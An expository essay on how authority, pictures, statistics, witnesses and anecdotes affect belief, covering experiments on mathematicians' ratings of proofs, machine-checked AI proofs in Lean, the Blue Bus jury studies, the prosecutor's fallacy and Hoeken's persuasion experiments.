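One was Gowers's heuristic argument that a million consecutive sevens occur somewhere in the digits of π. Another was a picture from a book by J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated twentieth-century British mathematician. It concerned a continuous, increasing function on the numbers from 0 to 1. If you apply such a function repeatedly, every starting point either stays fixed or approaches a point that stays fixed. Littlewood offered the picture as "the only proof needed".

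The third argument was a formal textbook proof that the nth prime number is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. It uses induction, which establishes the first case and then shows that each case follows from the earlier ones. The first prime, 2, equals its limit. Now suppose the first k primes are all within their limits. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a number that none of them divides. That number must have a new prime factor, so the next prime can be no bigger than it. The product of the first k limits is 2 to the power (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹), which is half of 2 to the power 2ᵏ, the limit for the next prime. Adding 1 does not take the product above that limit, so the next prime is within it too.

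Inglis and Mejia-Ramos ran two further experiments with mathematicians only. These are the mathematicians' average ratings, first without the source and then with it:

| Argument | Experiment 1 (190) | Experiment 2 (71) | Experiment 3 (214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers's heuristic argument | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Littlewood's picture | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Formal proof | 82 → 80 (textbook) | 79 → 79 (Pólya) | 90 → 84 (textbook) |

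In the first experiment, Gowers's name raised ratings by about 8 points for mathematicians and students combined. The increase among students alone was 4.7 points, barely more than its standard error, so the evidence that his name swayed them is weak. Littlewood's name raised the mathematicians' ratings by 17 points. The students' ratings were 41 without his name and 34 with it, a drop that could easily be chance. Naming the textbook made no detectable difference to either group.

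To test whether the textbook simply wasn't prestigious enough, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos replaced its proof in the second experiment with a harder one by George Pólya, a mathematician about as eminent as Gowers and Littlewood. Mathematicians rated it 78.7 with or without his name. This counts against that explanation, but it doesn't show that mathematicians ignore who wrote a formal proof. Only 60 people rated this proof, so the difference between the two ratings has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. In the same experiment, adding Gowers's name closed about a sixth of the gap between the anonymous rating and 100, and adding Littlewood's closed about two fifths. Similar shares of the gap for Pólya's proof would be only 4 to 8 points, too small for the experiment to detect.

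The third experiment tested whether the ambiguity of "persuaded" could explain the effect. A famous name might have led people to rate how far an argument changed their minds rather than whether it would pass in a journal, without making the argument itself any more convincing. So Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked how far participants were persuaded that the claim was true, given only the information in the argument. Both names still raised ratings, by 11 or 12 points, so a shift in how people read the question is an unlikely explanation.

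### Authority acts on doubt

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain these results with a simple model, in which the author's name matters only if readers are still uncertain about the argument after reading it. The textbook proof left little doubt, so the name had little effect, but Gowers's argument left plenty of doubt, so the name mattered.

The students' response to Littlewood's picture is harder to explain, because they rated it low and his name didn't raise their ratings. The proposed explanation is that they were sure the picture didn't count as a proof. Of the 36 students who commented on it, 13 objected that a picture is not a proof, and one called proving things with a graph "a cardinal sin". Only 2 of the 35 mathematicians who commented made that objection, while 12 discussed how close the picture came to a proof. The explanation is plausible, but Inglis and Mejia-Ramos inferred the students'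 certainty from these comments after seeing the ratings. A stricter test would measure people's doubt before telling them the author's name.

Relying on a name looks like an error in the third experiment, whose instructions limited participants to the information in the argument, but it looks more reasonable as a judgment of probability. One mathematician explained that Gowers, being reputable, would have mentioned any contrary evidence he knew of. A picture shows only one function and might hide an exception, but Littlewood would probably have known of one, so his name is some evidence that the picture generalises. A reader who can check every step of a proof does not need this evidence, so a sensible reader would show roughly the pattern in the model.

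Words can also make a picture more persuasive. In another experiment, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos gave 56 mathematicians and 58 students two images supporting Young's inequality, which compares the area of a rectangle with the sum of two areas bounded by a curve. Some participants also got a description of the images, written to add no deductive argument. More than half of those who read the description said the evidence showed that the claim was definitely true, compared with less than a quarter of the others. It would be a mistake to trust a picture more merely because it comes with text. However, the description explained which area stood for which part of the formula, and some people may have understood the picture only after reading it.

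### Proofs too long to check

The model predicts that mathematicians will also rely on authority for formal proofs if the proofs are too hard or long to check. None of the three experiments tested this, and a test would be difficult because a suitable proof might take a participant months to read.

Mathematicians report relying on authority in such cases. In one survey that Weber and colleagues describe, 72% of 118 mathematicians agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because an academic journal had published it. For proofs in respected journals, 83% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof because they trusted its author. Among 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% said they were often very confident in a manuscript's proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed. These are self-reports, but they contradict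 the view that mathematicians judge every proof independently of its author.

The history of very long proofs mostly fits the model too. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, would take more than 10,000 pages to prove in full. Most mathematicians accepted it though few had read a complete proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, recounts that mathematicians announced the classification's completion in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004, when two mathematicians closed it with more than 1,200 further pages. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. He concluded that such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

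A good reputation does not always win acceptance. Shinichi Mochizuki was a respected mathematician when he announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, in 2012. His reputation probably helped to get a very strange manuscript taken seriously. In 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair. A journal published the proof in 2021, but mathematicians in general have not accepted it. This would fit the model if a specific objection gives people a definite reason for disbelief where they had only vague uncertainty, but Inglis and Mejia-Ramos did not test that either.

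### Good and bad evidence from examples

Weber and colleagues argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a claim because of authority or examples, and that this can be reasonable. Some mathematicians say they check every result they use, but many accept published results to save time or because they can't follow proofs outside their own field. Teachers also rely on authority when they tell school students that π is irrational, because the proof is too hard for most students.

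They defend the use of examples by arguing that some sets of examples are much better evidence than others. Weber (2013) showed 97 mathematicians an argument that no term of a certain sequence is a perfect square. One group learned that a computer had checked 10,000 terms and found no squares. The other group learned that the remainders after division by 4 had alternated between 2 and 3 throughout those terms. A perfect square always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so no term would be a square if the pattern continued. The first group rated the argument's persuasiveness at 16 out of 100 on average, and the second rated it at 44.

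The likelihood ratio justifies that difference. Most large numbers aren't squares, so finding none is unsurprising even if one turns up later. But if the remainders were random, just twelve terms in a row would fit the alternating pattern only about once in 17 million tries.

The same reasoning applies to 1141n² + 1. Around a large number N, roughly one number in 2√N is a perfect square. If squares occurred in this sequence at that rate, we would expect about 0.9 of them among the first 10²⁵ terms, and the probability of finding none would be about 42%. So finding none favours the claim over chance by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. This example shows that a huge number of cases can be weak evidence, though not that examples are always weak evidence.

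Mathematicians disagree about how much such evidence is worth. Ratings of the pattern in the remainders ranged from 0 to 100, and 8 of the 49 people who saw it found it at least as persuasive as some proofs. Of all 97 participants in the study, 26 said that a large number of examples had at some point convinced them of a claim in their professional work.

Reading a proof does not guarantee certainty either. In two studies, researchers gave a total of 20 mathematicians the same two short arguments in elementary number theory. Selden and Selden, who had chosen the arguments, considered one clearly valid and the other clearly invalid. Only 14 mathematicians judged the first valid, and only 12 judged the second invalid. Longer proofs have more steps that could be wrong. If each step of a 1,000-step proof has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is about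 37%.

Weber and colleagues apply this defence only to believing a claim, not to proving it. They agree that students should learn that examples don't prove a general claim, and that a handful of cases is weak evidence. They also think that a student who relies mainly on authority, even when the authority is right, misses a chance to understand why the claim is true by working through a proof.

### How mathematicians accept AI-written proofs

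By 2026, AI systems were producing proofs faster than people could read them, and reading them was not always a reliable check. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified at the time, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. A polished manuscript can therefore mislead readers in the same way as the proof-like arguments that fooled students.

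Machine checking avoids this by not relying on a human reader to follow the steps. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. He had written it with the AI system Claude as 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied by a four-page note instead of a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

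A mathematical proof establishes a claim by valid deduction. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, applies the same test whoever wrote the proof, so a famous name can't make up for a missing step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log of his own checks, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Most people will never rerun these checks and so believe the result on testimony, though anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun them.

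A check in Lean establishes only the statement in the code, which may not be the theorem that people think it is. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural attempt to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard only that a paper came with checked code could easily think its main theorem had been checked when only a lesser result had.

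There was little doubt that the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis proved the right statement, because experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib beforehand and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. There was more doubt about OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five experts reviewed that proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also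 found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work.

The committee supplied expert judgement about what the theorem means, which no kernel can provide. Accepting the result therefore involves some appeal to authority, and the model from the earlier experiments predicts that the reviewers' names will matter most to readers who can't assess the definitions themselves. But these readers have more evidence than an endorsement, because the committee reported a specific defect and how it dealt with it, and released the Lean proofs so that other experts could check them.

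The 2027 rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, require another kind of evidence, a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC introduced the requirement because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the STOC list shows 1,665.

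The video is evidence that an author understands the paper. It is only indirect evidence that the proof is correct, since someone who understands a proof is more likely to have noticed a mistake in it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding his argument, and the proof was correct anyway. An author can also give a clear talk about a proof with a subtle gap. The organisers still treat the paper as the main thing to evaluate, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. That may be a sensible way to choose conference speakers, but such a rejection is little reason to doubt the theorem.

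## Statistics against a witness in the Blue Bus case

Jurors in an American civil trial are supposed to find for the plaintiff if her claim is more likely true than not, a standard that lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Many people read this as a probability above 50%. On that reading, two pieces of evidence that make a claim equally probable should lead jurors to the same verdict, but in experiments they often don't.

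### Mrs. Prob's dog

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit. Mrs. Prob was walking her dog along a county road when a bus swerved and killed it. She is colour-blind and can't say what colour the bus was. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road, and she sues Blue Bus. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability and Verdict* (Tripp, 2010) describes the case and repeats part of Wells's work.

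One group of jurors learned that the Blue Bus Company owned 80% of the buses and accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. This is naked statistical evidence, which Wells defines as probabilities that the event did not create and that existed before it or independently of it (quoted in Allen and Smiciklas, 2022, *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*). Another group heard from an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away, who had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. His past entries were right 80% of the time, whichever colour the bus was. If the two companies were equally likely to be responsible to begin with, his entry makes it 80% likely that the bus was blue.

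Both groups put the probability at about 80%, but the people who heard from the attendant were much more likely to find the company liable. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) named this the Wells effect in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*.

Tripp's small replication, an undergraduate thesis, shows what the effect looks like in numbers. It used another of Wells's statistical versions, in which an investigator compares the tyre tracks on the dog with all the buses in the county. Each company has ten buses. The tracks match eight of Blue's and two of Grey's, so eight of the ten matching buses are blue. Tripp also ran versions in which the figure was 40%. The counts below follow from the percentages in the thesis:

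| Evidence | Average estimate that Blue was responsible | Found Blue liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre tracks, 80% | 77% | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Attendant, 80% | 69% | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Tyre tracks, 40% | 44% | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Attendant, 40% | 46% | 6 of 21 (29%) |

In the 80% versions, the people who saw the tyre tracks gave a higher average probability than the attendant's group but fewer liability verdicts. They can't all have been applying a threshold of 50%. Their estimates averaged 77%, and since no estimate can exceed 100%, at least 14 of the 25 people must have put the probability above 50%, yet only 9 found the company liable. A higher threshold could explain that low number, but the attendant's group gave lower estimates, so the same threshold should usually have produced even fewer liability verdicts there.

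With so few people, the difference in verdicts at 80% could be chance. Across both levels of accuracy, 44% of those who heard from the attendant found Blue liable, compared with 24% of those who saw the tyre tracks, a difference just past the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Ignorance of the legal standard is unlikely to explain it, because Tripp told everyone what "preponderance of the evidence" means, quizzed them on it immediately, and excluded the 38 of 152 who still got it wrong.

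### Explaining the gap

Wells suggested that jurors use "fact-to-evidence reasoning", in which evidence affects their verdict only if their belief about what happened would change their belief about the evidence. A juror who decides that a grey bus hit the dog has to conclude that the attendant's log was wrong, but can still believe that Blue runs 80% of the traffic.

Niedermeier and colleagues tested this idea and several others in three experiments. As Tripp recounts, they wondered whether people prefer to base their beliefs on another person's, but mock jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. They also wondered whether jurors want somebody to commit to a yes or a no, but it made no significant difference whether the witness did. This result also counts against Wells's explanation, because jurors would have to reject a stated conclusion if the bus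 turned out to be grey.

The most successful explanation was ease of simulation, the idea that jurors are reluctant to find against a defendant when they can easily imagine how it could be innocent. If two of Grey's buses have matching tyres, jurors can easily picture one of them on the road. But when the researchers directly measured how easily people could imagine the alternative, this explained only part of the difference in verdicts. Surprise explained it no better. Two other psychologists, Sykes and Johnson, found in 1999 that surprise helped to explain verdicts when a witness said he believed that Blue had killed the dog, but not when jurors had only statistics.

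Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes replicated the Wells effect and ran four more experiments in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (2012). In one, they varied how well the evidence distinguished between the two companies. Verdicts changed along with probability estimates, so jurors do use probability. In another, they added a second witness with no value as evidence, who named either the same company as the first witness or a different one. This changed the verdicts but not the probability estimates.

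An aversion to statistics can't explain that result, since both sources were witnesses. Arkes and colleagues conclude that probability is only one of several factors that determine a verdict. The Wells effect is therefore a separate matter from whether anecdotes persuade people more than statistics do, because the two kinds of evidence in the Wells effect produce nearly the same beliefs but different decisions.

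### The argument for equal treatment

Whether the effect is a bias depends on whether equal probabilities deserve equal verdicts. Koehler and Shaviro (1990), in *Veridical Verdicts*, defend the view that they do, as far as accuracy is concerned. Applied to Mrs. Prob's case, their argument runs like this:

1. A verdict is accurate if it matches what happened. Courts can't always be right, so the best they can do for accuracy is to keep the expected number of wrong verdicts as low as possible.
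2. In a civil case, they do this by finding for whichever side is more likely to be right on the evidence.
3. All evidence carries a risk of error. Statistics only make the risk explicit.
4. The traffic figures and the attendant's log make it equally likely that the bus was blue.
5. So a court that finds Blue liable on the log but not on the figures gives up some accuracy.

In a hundred cases, each with an 80% chance that Blue is responsible, always finding against the plaintiff would produce about 80 wrong verdicts, compared with about 20 if the court always found for her.

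One objection is to the fourth premise. Thompson's *Are Juries Competent to Evaluate Statistical Evidence?* (1989) describes "anti-Bayesian" scholars who regard a company's share of the buses in a city as mere background information, which might not reflect the chance that this particular bus was the company's. That worry is reasonable for a real statistic, but it doesn't help the mock jurors much, because their own probability estimates already include any doubts they had about the figures.

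Jurors might also feel that a probability based on so little evidence is fragile, since one more fact could change it. Koehler and Shaviro accept that people care about this but deny that it affects accuracy. If you have to bet now and only want to maximise your expected winnings, a 60% probability based on little evidence is as good as one based on a lot.

The third premise suggests why statistical verdicts make people uneasy. In an example by the law professor Charles Nesson, 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard murder a guard while the other one hides, so a prisoner picked at random is 96% likely to be guilty. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that convicting on this evidence may differ from convicting on an eyewitness's word only because the risk of error is more obvious, and doubts that this could justify a strong moral distinction. A more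 obvious risk of error also can't explain the Wells effect, because Wells's jurors knew exactly how often the attendant was wrong.

A more basic objection is that the standard of proof might not be a probability threshold. Allen and Smiciklas report the legal scholar Michael Pardo's point that the paradox arises only if "preponderance" means a probability above 0.5 and the statistic correctly measures how strong the evidence is. If either assumption is false, a juror can say "80% likely" and "not liable" without contradiction. But this doesn't yet give the juror a reason to treat the attendant differently from the statistic.

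Koehler and Shaviro don't claim that accuracy is all that matters. Courts already exclude some reliable evidence for other reasons, such as to protect confidential conversations. Koehler and Shaviro also leave open whether courts should use more statistical evidence overall. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further, arguing that statistics alone should be enough for a verdict in both civil and criminal trials.

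### What a witness might add

Philosophers who want to justify the different treatment have looked for something that a witness provides and a statistic doesn't. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thinks it is a causal connection. In her example, a weaving taxi causes an accident at night in a town where six out of ten cabs belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If a party Red Cab gave its drivers that evening had turned into a drunken brawl, that would explain why one of its cabs was weaving. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has no such connection to the accident.

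Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. Figures showing that an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population can support an individual's claim of discrimination, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the refusal to hire that person. She also grants that a witness may be less reliable than a statistic. The causal connection matters to her because she compares giving a verdict to telling someone "I know". Suppose Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred can say that Bert will very probably lose, but he shouldn't say "I know you'll lose" and encourage Bert to throw the tickets away. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred was right by luck. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson holds that a correct verdict likewise shouldn't be correct just by luck.

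Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, attribute the difference to whether the belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. This differs from sensitivity in signal detection theory. If a grey bus had hit the dog, the attendant would probably have written "grey bus", and the jurors would not have blamed Blue. The traffic figures would have been the same whichever bus was responsible, so jurors who relied on them would still have blamed Blue.

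The philosopher Martin Smith holds instead that evidence properly supports a belief only if its failure would call for an explanation. If the attendant's entry is wrong, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a slip of the pen. If you conclude that the bus was blue because most buses are, and it was in fact grey, nothing has gone wrong. In the words of a post on Oxford University Press's blog, "you took a gamble and you lost". Enoch and colleagues think there is something right in Smith's view, but they find it unclear what makes a mistake "call for" an explanation and prefer to start from sensitivity.

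### Gatecrashers, DNA and tyre tracks

A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, John, and their only evidence is these numbers, which make it 99% likely that he is a gatecrasher. Each of the three accounts explains why a verdict against him seems wrong. On one, the trouble is that the numbers have no causal connection with how John got in. On another, it is that they would have been the same if he had bought a ticket. On the third, it is that his having bought a ticket would need no special explanation.

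The accounts give different results for DNA evidence. Suppose that blood at a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA profile, which one person in a million shares. For Thomson, the match is connected to the case, because it would be explained by the suspect having left the blood. The belief that he left it is also sensitive, since somebody else's blood would almost certainly have had a different profile. But Smith's test seems to put a DNA match in the same group as the gatecrasher statistic, because a coincidental match needs no more explanation than a lottery win does, although a laboratory error would need one. Allen and Smiciklas quote Smith's admission that his arguments "may have some revisionary implications".

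Courts often treat DNA as enough to establish identity. Allen and Smiciklas note that the Irish Supreme Court upheld a conviction in which it was the only evidence of identity. They also argue that American law does not especially disfavor naked statistics and lets them support a verdict if they are reliable. The best-known decision on the other side is *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, the 1945 Massachusetts case from which the Blue Bus example comes. Later accounts often add a percentage, but Thomson points out that the actual evidence contained no statistics, only that the defendant had the sole franchise for a bus line on the street where the accident happened.

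The accounts given by Thomson and by Enoch and colleagues don't easily explain how mock jurors treated the tyre tracks in Tripp's experiment. The bus that killed the dog made the tracks, so they are causally connected to the accident. If there were only two kinds of tyre, the tracks would also probably have been different had the bus been grey, because eight of Grey's ten buses had the other kind. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, the same as for the attendant's entry. Yet mock jurors were less willing to find Blue liable on the tracks than on the entry. Smith's test fits their behaviour better, since it would need no special explanation if one of Grey's two buses with matching tyres had been on the road. Ross, a philosopher, cites the Wells effect as evidence that people outside philosophy share the intuition against statistical proof. That seems right, but mock jurors apparently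 extend the intuition to evidence that some of the philosophical defences of it would accept.

Even a correct account of the intuition might not justify acting on it. Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would rather have your children live under a criminal justice system that convicts only on the philosophically better kind of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a fetish, and that courts shouldn't care about knowledge for its own sake. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, the same three authors stress that they never meant their account of knowledge to settle what evidence law should be. Pardo has argued that the relevant property is safety, roughly whether a belief could easily have been false, and Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against his view in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

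Their own case for treating statistics with suspicion is about incentives. If a court would find John guilty on the numbers whether or not he bought a ticket, the threat of a verdict gives him no reason to buy one. The same goes for bus companies. Suppose there are 100 accidents on a road where Blue runs 80% of the traffic, and each company causes accidents in proportion to its traffic. A court that always relies on the traffic figures will be wrong 20 times, each time at Blue's expense, and Grey will never pay for anything. A court that always follows a witness who is right 80% of the time will also be wrong 20 times, 4 times at Blue's expense and 16 times at Grey's. But each company will now usually pay for the accidents it causes, so it has a reason to drive carefully. Thompson adds that a plaintiff who can win on a statistic may have an incentive to hide more specific evidence that would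 hurt her case.

These are good reasons for a legal system to be wary of naked statistics, even if that makes its verdicts somewhat less accurate. They are less convincing as a defence of the mock jurors, who had to decide one case by the preponderance of the evidence, and nothing shows that they were thinking about incentives. Judged by accuracy, the jurors who thought Blue was probably responsible and refused to say so made a mistake. Whether they also broke the legal rule depends on what the rule means, which is the question Pardo raises. Relying on the worthless witness in Arkes and colleagues' experiment is harder to excuse, because a witness who is no more likely to name the right company than the wrong one adds nothing under any of these accounts.

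### The prosecutor's fallacy

Some errors about statistical evidence don't depend on a philosophical dispute. Suppose ten million people could have left the blood at the crime scene. About ten innocent people would match the one-in-a-million profile, along with the culprit, so without other evidence, the chance that a matching suspect is the culprit is about 1 in 11. Telling the jury that the suspect has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability that an innocent person would match with the probability that a matching person is innocent.

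Thompson and Schumann named the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). An experienced prosecutor had told one of them that if a suspect and the culprit shared a blood type found in 10% of people, the suspect was 90% likely to be guilty. By that logic, if every lawyer and 10% of people overall own a briefcase, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer.

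The probability that a suspect who matches is guilty depends on the other evidence. If that evidence makes him 20% likely to be guilty, then of 100 suspects in his position, 20 are guilty and all of them match. The other 80 are innocent, and 8 of them match by chance. So 20 of the 28 who match are guilty, or 71%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 4, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 10 (1 divided by 0.1) makes them 10 to 4. The shortcut can also work against the prosecution. If the other evidence made him 80% likely to be guilty, the match would raise this to about 98%, which is higher than the prosecutor's 90%.

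Thompson and Schumann also describe a "defense attorney's fallacy", the mistake of dismissing a match as irrelevant because many other people would match too. In a city of a million people, 10,000 have a blood type found in 1% of the population. But almost none of them were ever suspects, and the match still multiplies by 100 the odds that this suspect is guilty.

To see how common these errors are, Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a case about a man arrested near a robbed liquor store. His hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the robber's ski mask. Half of the students read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if he was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million. Both groups had the same statistic, but 22% of the first group put the probability of his guilt at exactly 98%, as the prosecutor's fallacy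 would suggest, compared with 4% of the second. The final estimates averaged 72% in the first group and 53% in the second. After learning of the match, 8% of the first group and 17% of the second didn't change their estimates, as the defence attorney's fallacy would suggest, though this difference could be due to chance.

Most students committed neither fallacy but still gave the match too little weight. Their average estimate of the probability of guilt rose from 25% to 63%, whereas applying Bayes' rule to each student's starting estimate gave an average of 93%. Part of that gap might arise because some students avoided the bottom of the scale in their starting estimates. A student who thought the man was only 5% likely to be guilty but wrote 25% should have ended at about 72%.

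The second experiment removed this problem by supplying the starting estimate. A detective thinks a murder suspect is 10% likely to be guilty, then learns that he has the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 shares. This should raise the estimate to about 92%. The 73 students read an argument for each fallacy. The prosecutor's argument was called correct by 29% of them and the defence attorney's by 68%, while only 22% recognised that both were wrong. On average, they thought the detective's estimate should be 31% after reading the prosecutor's argument and 24% after reading the defence's. They left it at 10% in more than half of all their answers.

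A student could reasonably have doubted the laboratory. Thompson reports proficiency tests in which analysts misclassified genetic markers in blood and semen 1 to 6% of the time. If an innocent man had a 5% chance of matching through a laboratory error, on top of the 1% chance of sharing the blood type, the detective's estimate should still be about 65%. An answer of 31% would be right only if an innocent man had about a 25% chance of matching.

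## Anecdotes, statistics and causes as support for a prediction

Mock jurors in the Blue Bus experiments believed a statistic about as much as a witness but were less willing to base a verdict on it. A prediction doesn't require a verdict, so experimenters can ask people how likely it seems. People usually support predictions with an anecdote about one earlier case, a statistic about many cases, or a causal account of why the predicted event should happen.

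Early experiments suggested that anecdotes persuade people more than statistics do. Hoeken (2001) reports in *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* that Baesler and Burgoon found 19 comparisons of the two. Anecdotes persuaded more in 13, statistics in 2, and the other 4 showed no difference. But the anecdotes were usually more vivid than the statistics. When Baesler and Burgoon wrote vivid and dull versions of both, statistics persuaded more.

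### The cultural centre in Doetinchem

Hoeken gave 324 people a made-up newspaper article about a council meeting in the Dutch town of Doetinchem. The mayor wanted to build a cultural centre, and some councillors feared that residents would have to cover its losses. The mayor replied that it would attract enough visitors and make a profit within four years. Each person read one of three arguments for this, all 75 words long:

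- **Anecdote:** A similar centre in Groningen had made a profit within four years. Hoeken deliberately chose a poor comparison, since Groningen is much larger, has a university and lies in a different part of the country.
- **Statistic:** A study of 27 centres, in towns of varying size across the Netherlands, found that on average they had made a profit within four years.
- **Causes:** Many people from nearby towns were travelling to a faraway cultural centre, a popular cinema in the area had burnt down, and Doetinchem had a growing number of well-off, well-educated residents.

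Readers first rated how probable the profit was and then rated the argument. These are the averages on seven-point scales, with the correlation between the two ratings:

| Argument | Belief in the profit | Rated quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.66 |
| Statistic | 4.17 | 3.95 | 0.58 |
| Causes | 3.62 | 3.91 | 0.38 |

The statistic was the most persuasive argument, by about a third of a standard deviation. Readers found all three arguments equally vivid, so vividness can't explain its advantage. The causes were no more persuasive than the anecdote, yet readers rated them almost a full point higher, as high as the statistic. This mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in belief between the causes and the anecdote has a margin of error of about 0.36 points, so the causes were probably at most 0.3 points more persuasive.

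No participants read the article without an argument, so the results rank the three arguments but don't show how much any of them persuaded people, or whether the anecdote persuaded anyone.

### When ratings and beliefs disagree

Hoeken suggests that readers noticed how sound the causal argument was only when asked to reflect on it, after they had stated their belief. Another possibility is that people think causal arguments are convincing in general and rate them accordingly, even when the arguments don't persuade them. Hoeken also considers whether readers distrusted the causes because the mayor gave them, while an independent organisation provided the statistic. He argues that distrust should have lowered the quality ratings too.

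The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. The belief questions were about whether the centre would make a profit, but four of the five quality questions were about how well the argument supported the claim that it would attract enough visitors. All three causes are reasons to expect visitors, and none concerns costs. A reader could therefore, without contradiction, think the causes strongly support the claim about visitors and still doubt that the centre would make a profit. The anecdote and the statistic were about centres that had made money, so for those arguments the two kinds of question were closer in meaning.

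*The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (2002) reports a similar gap in another of Hoeken's experiments. The claim was that extra streetlights in Haaksbergen would sharply reduce burglaries. Some people read that burglaries had fallen by an average of 42% in 48 towns with extra lights. Others read about a 42% fall in a single town, which either resembled Haaksbergen or didn't. People rated the dissimilar town as less relevant than the similar one or the 48 towns, but all three arguments persuaded them equally.

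Anyone who asks evaluators to score arguments has to decide whether the scores are meant to predict which argument will change minds or to identify which is stronger. The quality ratings from Doetinchem would have wrongly predicted how persuasive the argument from causes was. But ratings may be a better guide than beliefs to which argument is stronger, because people could see the problem with using a dissimilar town as evidence when asked about relevance, even though it didn't affect how strongly they believed the claim.

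A high correlation between ratings and beliefs doesn't show that the ratings measure persuasion either. Readers who already expected a profit would tend to rate any argument for it more highly, as in the experiments on belief bias. A better design would ask about the same claim in both questions and give some people no argument, to measure the change in belief separately.

### Twenty claims and four kinds of support

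The 2002 follow-up used twenty claims, so its results didn't depend on one cultural centre. The researchers asked 160 rail passengers to rate how likely each claim was on a five-point scale. Each passenger saw four claims with an anecdote, four with a statistic, four with a causal account, four with an expert's endorsement and four with no support. Every claim appeared in all five forms across the five versions of the booklet.

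One claim was that relaxation rooms in offices sharply reduce sick leave in the Netherlands. The anecdote was about Thomas Kepers, who had not called in sick since he started using his office's relaxation room. The statistic was that a large study had found 24% less sick leave at companies with such rooms. The causal explanation was that an hour's relaxation a day reduces stress and makes employees healthier. The expert was a professor who said in a book that the rooms work.

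After subtracting the average rating for unsupported claims, the researchers found that anecdotes persuaded less than each of the other three. The differences among those three were small enough to be due to chance. Causal accounts did better here than in Doetinchem, perhaps because they supported the claim that the passengers rated.

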